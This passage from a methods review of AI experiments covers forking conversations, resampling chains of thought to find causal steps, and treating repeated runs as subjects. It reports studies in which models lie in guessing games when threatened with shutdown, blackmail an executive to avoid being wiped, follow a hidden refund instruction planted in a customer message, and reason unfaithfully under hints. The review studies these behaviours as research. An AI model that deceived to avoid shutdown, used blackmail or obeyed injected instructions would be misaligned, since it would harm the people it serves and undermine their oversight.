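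The timing of the fork made little difference. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-OSS 120B with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. The model passed 8% to 18% of games in ordinary chat and at least 94% in the other two conditions.

Results were less clear in a second game, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. Ordinary chat models passed 2% to 26% of these games. Keeping the reasoning raised this to between 54% and 82% for three of the models, but Qwen3 32B, which tended to give away the illness during the conversation, reached only 16%.

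### Why one conversation would have looked normal

A person playing Hangman against one of these models would probably have noticed nothing wrong. A model that has just said no to "puzzle" can take that answer into account and keep saying no. If the model instead says yes to "planet", the game ends, and the player never learns that it would also have said yes to "puzzle".

Waiting for a contradiction is a slow way to find out whether a model has picked an object. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of an object, then asked how it compared with others, for example whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o answered about 75 questions on average before its answers ruled out every object on the researchers' list. In 13.5% of games, it reached the limit of 250 questions without contradicting itself. A contradiction would also be weak evidence that the model had not picked an object,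 since a player who had picked one could have made a mistake.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3's reasoning summary first gave the secret word as GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word had an A, the new summary gave it as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. Without the summaries, the player would have seen only an ordinary wrong guess.

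### What a "no" from every copy means

The same pattern of answers can mean different things depending on the text before the fork. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) also played 20 questions with models and asked each copy about a different object, but they required the model to write down its chosen object in every reply. The choice was therefore already in the text when they copied the conversation. They counted a game as deceptive if every copy said no.

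No model denied every object when the instructions contained only the rules. When the instructions added that the model would lose if it confirmed the object and that losing meant immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.72% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. These denials conflict with a choice in the transcript, whereas GPT-OSS 20B, which often denied every candidate in ordinary Hangman, had no stored word to lie about. However, Marioriyad and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no answers, so a model that switched to a different object in each copy would also count as deceptive.

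Researchers disagree about what changing answers show. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) copied the conversation after every turn of a guessing game and asked the copy which item the model had chosen. The original conversation continued without the question. The answer changed at some point in nearly all games, and GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's internal belief about the target was drifting.

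Shkolnikov objects that the model had not made a choice that it could drift away from. Each copy shows only what the model would answer at that moment, after processing the new question. In Shkolnikov's own tests, answers drifted in much the same way when the model had only been told to choose, and the drift almost disappeared when a choice was in the context. Shkolnikov's reading seems better. The side copies are a sound way to measure how a model's likely answer changes over a conversation, but a change in that answer does not show that the model held an earlier belief.

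### What a copied transcript can miss

An accurate fork must include everything the model would have had access to on the next turn of the original conversation. That includes the model's earlier reasoning if the chat system keeps it between turns. If the system discards the reasoning after each reply, a copy of the visible text is complete.

Private notes are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the chat. GPT-OSS 120B passed 98% of games with its note and 12% without it, so if Baldelli and colleagues had copied only the visible conversation, they would have been testing the version without the note. Commercial chatbots also store information outside the visible conversation. According to Huang and colleagues, ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier conversations in February 2024, and its main competitors followed by the middle of 2025. A researcher who forks a conversation in such a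 product has to check that every copy starts with the same memories and that no copy adds memories that later copies can read.

Copying an agent midway also requires copying the state of its tools. Shkolnikov describes a security test in which the surrounding software kept track of the task and models exchanged messages stored outside their contexts. A copy of one model's transcript would include neither the software's record of the task nor those messages. Similarly, a coding agent's transcript may mention a file that exists only on the original machine. If all the copies share that machine, one may delete a file that another needs, causing the carry-over that forking was meant to remove. Each copy of the agent therefore needs its own copy of the disk.

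Researchers who run a model on their own computers can save its computed internal state as well as the text. Shkolnikov saved this state at the fork and restored it before every question. This also avoids the rounding differences that come with pasted transcripts.

### Edited histories

In many of these experiments, the experimenter wrote part of the model's side of the conversation. Shkolnikov wrote the "DONE", and Armstrong wrote the first answers. One might object that a model continuing such a transcript is not the same subject as one that wrote the words itself.

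Identical earlier text gives the same probabilities for what comes next whether the model or the experimenter wrote it, because nothing in the weights, context or draws records the writer. Shkolnikov also let the sampler pick an option and then placed that choice in the conversation. The model's later answers followed it in about 99% of copies, much as they followed the choice the experimenter had supplied.

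Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an improvising actor whose character takes shape as the conversation goes on. On this view, editing a copied conversation can change the character who answers, even though the weights stay the same. If a researcher rewrites turn three so that a polite assistant insults the user, we may learn about rude characters from the replies in turn four, but very little about how the assistant normally behaves.

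How much this matters depends on the claim. Armstrong compared two edited copies with each other, so the difference between them shows the effect of the edit whether or not the model would have given both answers. A claim about what the model does in real conversations also requires evidence that the model could plausibly have written the inserted text itself. Shkolnikov's "DONE" easily meets this requirement, since the instructions asked for exactly that word.

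## Resampling from a chosen point to find what caused a decision

Asking a model different questions in copies of a conversation shows what it would say at one moment. To find which part of its reasoning led to an answer, researchers cut a chain of thought at successive sentences and let the model continue many times from each cut.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, continuations became less and less likely to end at 19. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply, although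 the model did not reach 19 until more than 20 sentences later.

An older method stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. This misses the effect of sentence 13, which makes a plan, because the model has to answer before it can carry the plan out. Calculations seemed to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues forced answers in this way, but when they let the model finish, the most influential sentences were those that made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

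### Comparing continuations with and without a sentence

The procedure for one sentence is as follows.

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and generate 100 continuations. Each starts with a new sentence in place of the original.
2. Put the original sentence back and generate 100 continuations from the point just after it.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
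4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

For the third step, a separate program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar two lists are. Bogdan and colleagues counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for their data, which was about 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They call the result *counterfactual importance*:

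importance of S = D_KL[p(answer without S) ‖ p(answer with S)]

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)) over all possible answers a, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose a model blackmails someone in 60% of continuations with a certain sentence and 40% without it. Then

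importance = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ −0.162 + 0.243 = 0.081 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

With 100 runs on each side, the standard error of the 20-point difference is √(0.24/100 + 0.24/100), or about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 points. If only 20 of the runs without the sentence remain after the third step, the standard error rises to 12 points and the interval includes zero. Sampling error also makes unimportant sentences look important, because the divergence cannot be negative. Even if the true rate were the same on both sides, the divergence between two sets of 100 runs would average about 0.01 nats.

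The divergence does not show the direction of an effect either. A sentence that lowered the blackmail rate from 60% to 40% would also score 0.081. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, add that the score can rise when probability merely moves between answers that nobody is interested in. They use a signed difference, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

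advantage of a step = P(outcome, continuing after the step) − P(outcome, continuing before it)

In one geometry solution, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake. Checking the problem's set-up did not change the probability of its eventual answer, but later checking the coordinates of a single point raised it from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look much alike, so a reader would have had no reason to pick the second as more important. In solutions by a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

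### Did self-preservation cause the blackmail?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised to test whether models would harm the companies that use them. In the paper's version, the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a firm's email. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex in seven minutes and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Their chains of thought contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which make self-preservation the obvious explanation.

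The team used four reasoning models with public weights: two from the Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra. They collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the endings into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The same model labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

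All these kinds of sentence looked about equally influential when measured by ordinary counterfactual importance. But when a sentence is removed, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later, so many of the continuations meant to lack the idea still contain it. Macar and colleagues therefore measured an idea's *resilience*. They cut before the sentence, generated a continuation and looked for the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If the match was close enough, they cut again before the new sentence and repeated the process. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea stops reappearing. Statements about survival had the lowest scores in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

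The team then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never came back. Sentences that made a plan now stood out, while sentences about self-preservation scored 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If the blackmail rate were about 50%, a score that small would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding statements about survival to the chain of thought also had almost no effect.

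The high score for plans is less informative than it looks. A continuation in which nothing like "threaten to expose Kyle" appears can hardly end in blackmail, so selecting continuations without a plan comes close to selecting them by outcome. Such selection is more likely to create a difference than to hide one, so it does not explain the result for self-preservation, but low variation in the outcome might. The scores are below the 0.01 nats that chance would produce with evenly balanced outcomes and 100 runs on each side. Either the calculation pooled many runs, or the outcome hardly varied at many of the points tested, and no sentence at those points could have had much influence.

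Even an effect of exactly zero would apply only to what the model wrote. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the context of every continuation, so a model could react to the threat whether or not it wrote about survival. To test the effect of the threat itself, an experimenter would have to change the emails. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and do not rule out a self-preservation motive that the model never writes down. They argue that a model reasoning about a complicated situation usually has to write down its goals to use them, which makes the result suggestive evidence against such a motive.

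### Sentences the model would have written itself

Text has the same effect on a model whoever wrote it, but experimenters tend to write sentences that the model would not have produced at that point. To find out how much this matters, Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing and whistleblowing by adding sentences to their reasoning that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model's reasoning in another run. The team compared these with *on-policy text*, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. To get it, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

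The inserted sentences mostly changed the final blackmail rate very little. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely in some cases. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion, and in mathematics it was partly reversed:

| | Handwritten: no visible effect | On-policy: no visible effect | Handwritten: change of plan | On-policy: change of plan |
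|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

Macar and colleagues suggest that correcting a calculation depends less on context than changing strategy does. Inserted sentences may also differ in content from those the model writes itself. The model's own sentence can respond to the plan it has just described, as "However, that's speculative" does, whereas a stock expression of doubt fits anywhere and is easy to ignore. In a further test that supports this reading, an AI agent that could see the model's word probabilities wrote the sentences to insert, and these also had less effect than on-policy text.

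A researcher who inserts a handwritten warning and sees no change can't conclude that doubts have no influence on the model. Using sentences sampled from the model itself (on-policy text) avoids this problem, but can only test thoughts the model sometimes has. If none of several hundred candidate sentences raises an ethical concern, the experimenter has to write one, and the result describes a situation that would rarely arise by itself.

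### Causes that never appear in the text

Resampling finds influential sentences, but a chain of thought may not mention everything that influenced the decision. If a prompt says that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model may switch to B without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without such a hint, 100 times each. They chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each question picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

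They then moved the reasoning to a prompt without the hint. They pasted in the first sentence and sampled 100 answers, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. The model without the hint also did not immediately reject the pasted reasoning. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of responses, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less common when the prompt included a hint.

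The rising curve is weaker evidence than the missing "Wait"s, which were found by comparing hinted and unhinted responses directly. Any chain of thought that ends at B will lead a reader towards B, even one written without a hint. To show that the hint caused the slope, the experiment would also need to transplant unhinted reasoning that happened to reach the same wrong answer.

Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked a small Qwen3 model to judge whether people describing real conflicts were in the wrong, with or without a hint towards one verdict. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the verdict. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In many cases the verdict was probably settled before the reasoning began. The two results are compatible because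 a hint that stays in the prompt can produce the same verdict whatever the reasoning contains, so removing a sentence makes no difference. Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint shows how much of the hint's effect the sentences can produce by themselves.

A hiring experiment shows how a cause the model doesn't state can affect its decision through ordinary sentences in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level computing job, using the same résumé with names typical of Black or White men and women. They grouped similar sentences from many chains of thought and measured how the chance of a yes changed after each. Remarks that the job was only mid-level often lowered that chance. With one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised it by 7.5 points. Sentences that appeared more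 often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of a yes, though the correlation was modest (0.25). The model almost never mentioned race or sex as a reason.

The same experiment shows why counting how often a sentence precedes an answer is not enough to find what caused the answer. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

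### Redoing one step of an agent's work

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To find which step caused the refund, Shah's software goes back to each step, lets the agent choose again and runs the task to the end. It does this several times for each step.

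Resampling can identify the wrong step as the cause. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 40% of runs, whatever happened during the lookup, and the recorded run ended in a refund. If an investigator resamples from the lookup, only 40% of the new runs end in a refund, because the agent also makes the later decision again. Resampling from the decision gives the same 40%, so the lookup seems just as important as the decision. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome. Here that is the decision, because by the time the agent issues the refund, its choice is already in the context.

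The sentence-level method avoids the problem by comparing continuations from just before a sentence with continuations from just after it. In both sets, the model makes every later choice afresh. Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar comparison for agents in *ReplayRCA*. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which small models handled refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. Each of 13 models, including two that had produced some of the failures, then read every run and proposed a different action at one step.

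To test a proposal, the software starts the simulation again and repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step, checking that every response matches the record exactly. It then carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues by itself five times. As a placebo, the software also repeats the agent's own original action at the same step and lets the agent continue another five times. The score is

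causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In one run, the agent had paid compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Three of the proposed corrections gave these results:

| Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
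| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

In the placebo runs at step 42, where the agent repeated its own action, it completed the task three times out of five, and the correction prevented it from doing so. Without the placebo, the correction would look merely useless rather than harmful. The agent's own action, if someone had proposed it as a "correction", would also have looked as effective as the useful change at step 34, which had three successes out of five too.

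Across all 62 failures, repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. After subtracting the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, close to the zero expected from a correction that changes nothing. Canale and Soulis had tried to exclude runs that recovered easily by first replaying each run from just before its first irreversible action. The failures they kept had succeeded in only 3.5% of those replays. Part of the gap between 3.5% and 27.7% may be regression to the mean, since they used the same replays to choose which runs to keep. But the chance of recovery also varies from step to step, so a placebo measured at one step cannot replace one measured at another.

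The best investigator, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Results for a single failure are imprecise, because with five runs on each side the standard error of the difference can exceed 30 points. The score also measures whether a correction works, so a correction that scores well may not be at the step where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the payment could get a full score.

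### What an agent needed to read

An experimenter can also change what an agent sees. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a small Qwen model answer questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the model read, they deleted it from the search results and reran the search from that point. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first search found a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. That passage alone was not enough to answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

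The team measured how useful each document was to a reader who saw nothing else, and how much deleting it changed the agent's answer, next search and number of searches. Across 23,322 observations from a sample of 1,000 questions, the correlation between the two measures was −0.026. The team classified 35.7% of the documents as bridges, meaning that they were useless to a reader who saw nothing else but helped the agent.

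That percentage depends heavily on an experiment with no described placebo. The agent ran at temperature 0, but small numerical differences can still change a reply at that setting. Removing any document also changes the context enough to tip a close choice between words, so some deletions will help or hurt by chance. The typical deletion had no effect, and on average the agent's answers were very slightly better without the document. If chance produced much of the remaining variation, the correlation would be near zero even if the documents that mattered were the ones a reader would choose. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that 35.7% is almost exactly what two unrelated measures would give, so it adds little evidence beyond the correlation. Replaying each search with nothing deleted would show how much of the variation comes from the replay itself.

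The agent's next search gives better evidence that agents pick up useful names and search for them. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in that search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. However, the team could not show that the effect was concentrated in the bridge documents.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

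All these methods test whether the outcome would have been different without one step. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. The victim would have died even if one of the shots had not been fired, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

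Chains of thought often contain redundant causes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting a single step usually made no meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), researchers tested ten questions by replacing steps with faulty ones and letting the model continue. When they removed the steps whose corruption did little harm, the average importance score of the remaining steps rose from 0.41 to 0.88.

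Du and colleagues point out that even a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero. If a model evaluates a logical expression and would reliably work out the same intermediate result after any cut, writing that result down does not change the chance of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on it. Zero advantage means that the step was predictable from what came before. Filtering out similar replacements helps little when there are hardly any different ones to compare the step with.

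Two steps can also cause a failure together. Shah built an artificial example in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the software redoes it. Both went wrong in the recorded run. Redoing either step alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 91 points, from 100% to 9%.

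To divide the credit between the steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed in place. Fixing the first step as it went in the recorded run, while leaving the second free, raises the failure rate 21 points, from 9% to 30%. If the second is already fixed, fixing the first raises the rate 70 points, from 30% to 100%. Each step's share is the average, 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points and gave almost nothing to an irrelevant third step. These tests used artificial processes with known causes, so they check the arithmetic but not how well the method works on real agents.

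### Limits of the method

Any result that depends on removing an idea also depends on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same idea. If the threshold is the median similarity, half of all pairs in the data count as similar whatever the subject. A strict threshold leaves few continuations that count as lacking the idea, while a loose one lets paraphrases through. Two sentences on the same topic can also score as similar when they contradict each other, such as a plan to send a threat and a decision not to send it. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

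**Settled decisions.** If a model always gives the same answer, no sentence can change that answer's probability. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the hiring study used eight prompts that got a yes 46% of the time on average. Many decisions are more settled than these. In Du and colleagues' tests of a small model in reasoning mode, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards. Investigators may care most about a model that blackmails every time, but they would have to change the prompt to find out why it does.

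A chain of thought can have hundreds of steps. If 300 of them have no effect on the outcome and a researcher tests each one separately at the usual 5% level, about 15 will seem to matter by chance. Du and colleagues instead look for lasting jumps in the outcome's probability along the whole chain, so they also use the runs from neighbouring steps.

**Restoring the surroundings.** An experimenter can reset a simulated shop to any earlier state but cannot undo a real bank transfer. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agents, lists such irreversible operations among the obstacles to replay. Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools for this reason.

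Resampling from every sentence takes a lot of computation. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence and an average of half the text left to write, analysing one answer takes about 30 million tokens. *ReplayRCA* used a total of 822 million input tokens, including development and pilot runs. The hiring study used fewer tokens by generating a single continuation from each sentence and averaging over similar sentences in many chains of thought. This method can show the usual effect of a kind of sentence, but it cannot explain one particular decision.

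Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid resampling by blocking the model from using a sentence and measuring how the probabilities of later words change. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the results of several such blocks to estimate how much each part of the reasoning contributed to a later part. Its estimates apply to the text the model wrote, while resampling also accounts for other reasoning the model might have written. Blocking has a weakness similar to that of handwritten sentences, because the model has to process text with a gap it would never normally encounter.

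## Thousands of runs of one model: how many subjects is that?

Anyone who can run a model 100 times from the same starting point can usually run it 10,000 times, which makes rare behaviour measurable. If a model threatens its user in one run out of 1,000, an experimenter has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour in 100 runs, but only a 5% chance in 3,000. Extra runs also reduce sampling noise as far as the budget allows. When half of a model's answers are yes, the standard error of the estimated rate is 5 percentage points after 100 runs and half a point after 10,000.

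All this precision concerns one model's answers to one prompt. A biologist who adds fertiliser to one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each has 100 measurements but only two ponds. If the ponds already differed, more samples will only measure that difference more precisely. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as if each came from a separate unit is a mistake ecologists call *pseudoreplication*. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes the equivalent for language models, in which a researcher collects 1,000 replies from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants. The resulting confidence intervals are far too narrow.

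### Twenty prompts with fifty runs each

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model misleads customers, writes 20 customer conversations and runs the model 50 times on each. The results vary between runs of the same conversation because of the random draws (run variance). They also vary between conversations, because some tempt the model more than others (prompt variance). With P prompts and R runs of each,

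variance of the mean = prompt variance / P + run variance / (P × R)

Doing more runs reduces only the part that comes from run variance. How much this matters depends on the *intra-prompt correlation*, which is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Suppose it is 0.3, and set the total variance to 1. Then

variance of the mean = 0.3/20 + 0.7/1,000 = 0.0157

If every run had its own prompt, N runs would give a variance of 1/N. Since 1/0.0157 is about 64, the 1,000 runs are worth about 64 independent observations. Survey statisticians get the same answer from Leslie Kish's design effect, which here is 1 + 0.3 × (50 − 1) = 15.7, and 1,000/15.7 is about 64. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Kish's formula in a discussion of what to count. The true standard error is about four times what the researcher would get by treating all the runs as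 independent.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth in independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 67 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This calculation treats the 20 conversations as a sample from a larger set. If the researcher cares only about those 20, prompt variance drops out and the 1,000 runs count as 1,000 independent observations. Prompt variance also matters less when the researcher compares two conditions on the same conversations. Subtracting one result from the other for each conversation cancels out how tempting that conversation is in general, leaving the variation between conversations in how much the change of condition matters.

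### Variation between models and training procedures

A claim about more than one model has to allow for two further kinds of variation. Models trained in the same way can differ by chance, and training procedures differ in their data and methods. If M models trained by one procedure all receive the same P prompts, with R runs of each, the formula becomes

variance of the mean = model variance / M + prompt variance / P + interaction / (M × P) + run variance / (M × P × R)

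where the interaction measures how far different models react to different prompts. A study of one model has M = 1, so the model variance stays at full size however many prompts and runs the researcher adds. The formula contains no term for the training procedure, because a study that uses only one procedure has no way to estimate how much the choice matters.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction between sources of variation. Averaging within one design reduces the variation from test items, wordings and repeated runs. The effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method shrink only if researchers repeat the work with other choices. Otherwise, researchers should report how much the result depends on the choices they made.

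*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures several of these components separately. The researchers asked each question with 10 random seeds to measure run variation, then in 30 wordings at temperature 0 to measure prompt variation. They also compared the models' average answers. If a model gave fewer than two usable answers, they recorded its run variation as undefined, because a value of zero would have made a model that always refused look perfectly stable.

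How much results vary between runs, compared with between prompts, depends on the task. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of hinting at a user's background, such as a name or an earlier conversation. GPT-5.2's results varied 5 to 18 times as much between kinds of hint as between runs, so more runs with one kind of hint would have added little. Differences between runs matter more in creative work, where *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt. A researcher who takes one run per prompt can easily mistake some of this variation for an effect of the prompt.

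### Is the participant a run, a persona or a model?

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chatbots how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They simulated 30 "LLM-participants" for each model, each a separate series of requests with its own seed for choosing and ordering the questions. People doing this task rate gains and losses of the same size about equally strongly, but the models mostly rated gains more strongly. This pattern appeared in 210 of the 270 LLM-participants and, on average, in eight of the nine models.

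The count of 270 is much less informative than it looks. In this version of the task, every LLM-participant rated the same 40 wins and losses. The seed could change only the order of the questions, which made no difference because each question was asked in a fresh conversation. Each model's 30 LLM-participants were therefore repeated runs of the same 40 prompts. For a claim about chatbots in general, the relevant figure is eight out of nine models, and those nine came from only six companies.

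The case for counting LLM-participants as separate subjects is better in another version, where two of the models saw their own earlier ratings before giving the next one. The LLM-participants then differed from one another. For some, the strength of the rating rose in proportion to the amount, while others rated small and large sums almost equally strongly. Early random choices stayed in the context and shaped later ones, so each series of ratings had something like its own history. But each model's LLM-participants still came from the same weights, and running 30 more would show only what else those weights can produce.

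Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues for studying the persona, the character a model plays, as in Shanahan and colleagues' comparison of a model to an improvising actor. Every experiment tests some character, so a model's failure at a task shows only that nobody has yet found a character that can do it. Milička recommends making personas and settings as varied as possible, and generalising only to the same model with similarly chosen prompts. Because a persona is part of the prompt, varying it is a good way to sample prompts widely. It does not turn the personas into separate subjects, and Milička does not treat them as independent.

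Milička also holds that repeated runs of one prompt are not independent trials, because they all sample the same distribution. But statisticians call separate draws from one distribution independent observations. Lin says more accurately that fresh runs may be independent draws from one model's distribution but are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Such runs provide excellent evidence about that distribution but none about any other.

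In a practical guide for psychologists, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), the *unit of analysis* depends on the question. It is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion, which can be the run, the prompt or the model. This seems right, and it largely dissolves the dispute. Applied to the misled customers, and extended to training, it gives:

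| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| This model misleads the customer in 30% of runs of this conversation | Runs |
| This model often misleads customers | Conversations |
| This training procedure produces models that mislead customers | Models trained separately by that procedure |
| Language models in general mislead customers | Training procedures |

Few studies have enough models for the last claim. According to *GYROval*, in studies that compare 11 to 20 models, significance tests meant to give 5% false positives give 8% to 12%. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only. The models are also not fully independent of each other. Milička points out that they learn from much the same text, and that newer ones learn partly from text that older ones generated.

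Some claims need evidence from only one model. A researcher can refute the claim that no language model can do a certain task by finding one model that does it.

### A thousand runs with the same answer

Runs of one model can differ very little. In an early attempt to use runs in place of people, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, 2023) repeated 14 psychology studies with a version of GPT-3.5, using about 1,000 runs for each. They kept the temperature at its default of 1 and expected varied answers. In six of the studies, all or nearly all the runs gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on, so the planned statistics were unusable.

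One of these questions asked about political views. The model identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when the researchers reversed the order of the options, it identified as liberal in 99.3%. Near-perfect agreement among 1,000 runs therefore did not show that the model had a stable opinion. Almost all the variance lay between the two versions of the prompt, so 1,000 runs of one version gave little more information than a single run.

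Low variation can also make effects look very large. Psychologists often report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A 1-point difference gives a d of 0.8 if the standard deviation is 1.25, as it might be among people, but a d of 10 if it is 0.1, as it might be across runs of one model. In a study of how generous a gift seems, Park and colleagues found a d of 9.25 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.78 in a large replication with people.

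The size of d also depends on temperature, which the experimenter sets. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, generated answers to behavioural studies with four models, including GPT-4o, and found that low variance due to temperature biased the estimated effects. Reporting the difference in its original units, such as points on the rating scale, at least avoids dividing by a standard deviation that depends partly on temperature.

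Newer models still often give nearly uniform answers. In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg also had their nine models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of the trials in which it was worth more on average. In a version about buying shares, the two models tested were almost perfectly predictable under most conditions, and only one condition left enough variation to estimate how strongly a model avoided losses. This uniformity is less surprising than uniform political opinions, because a model can work out which option is worth more, but it causes the same difficulty for statistics designed for people.

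### Training the same model ten times

The nearest thing to a second individual is another model trained from scratch by the same procedure with a different random seed. The seed determines the initial random values of the weights and the order of the training text, so two models with different seeds end up with different weights even though they train on the same text.

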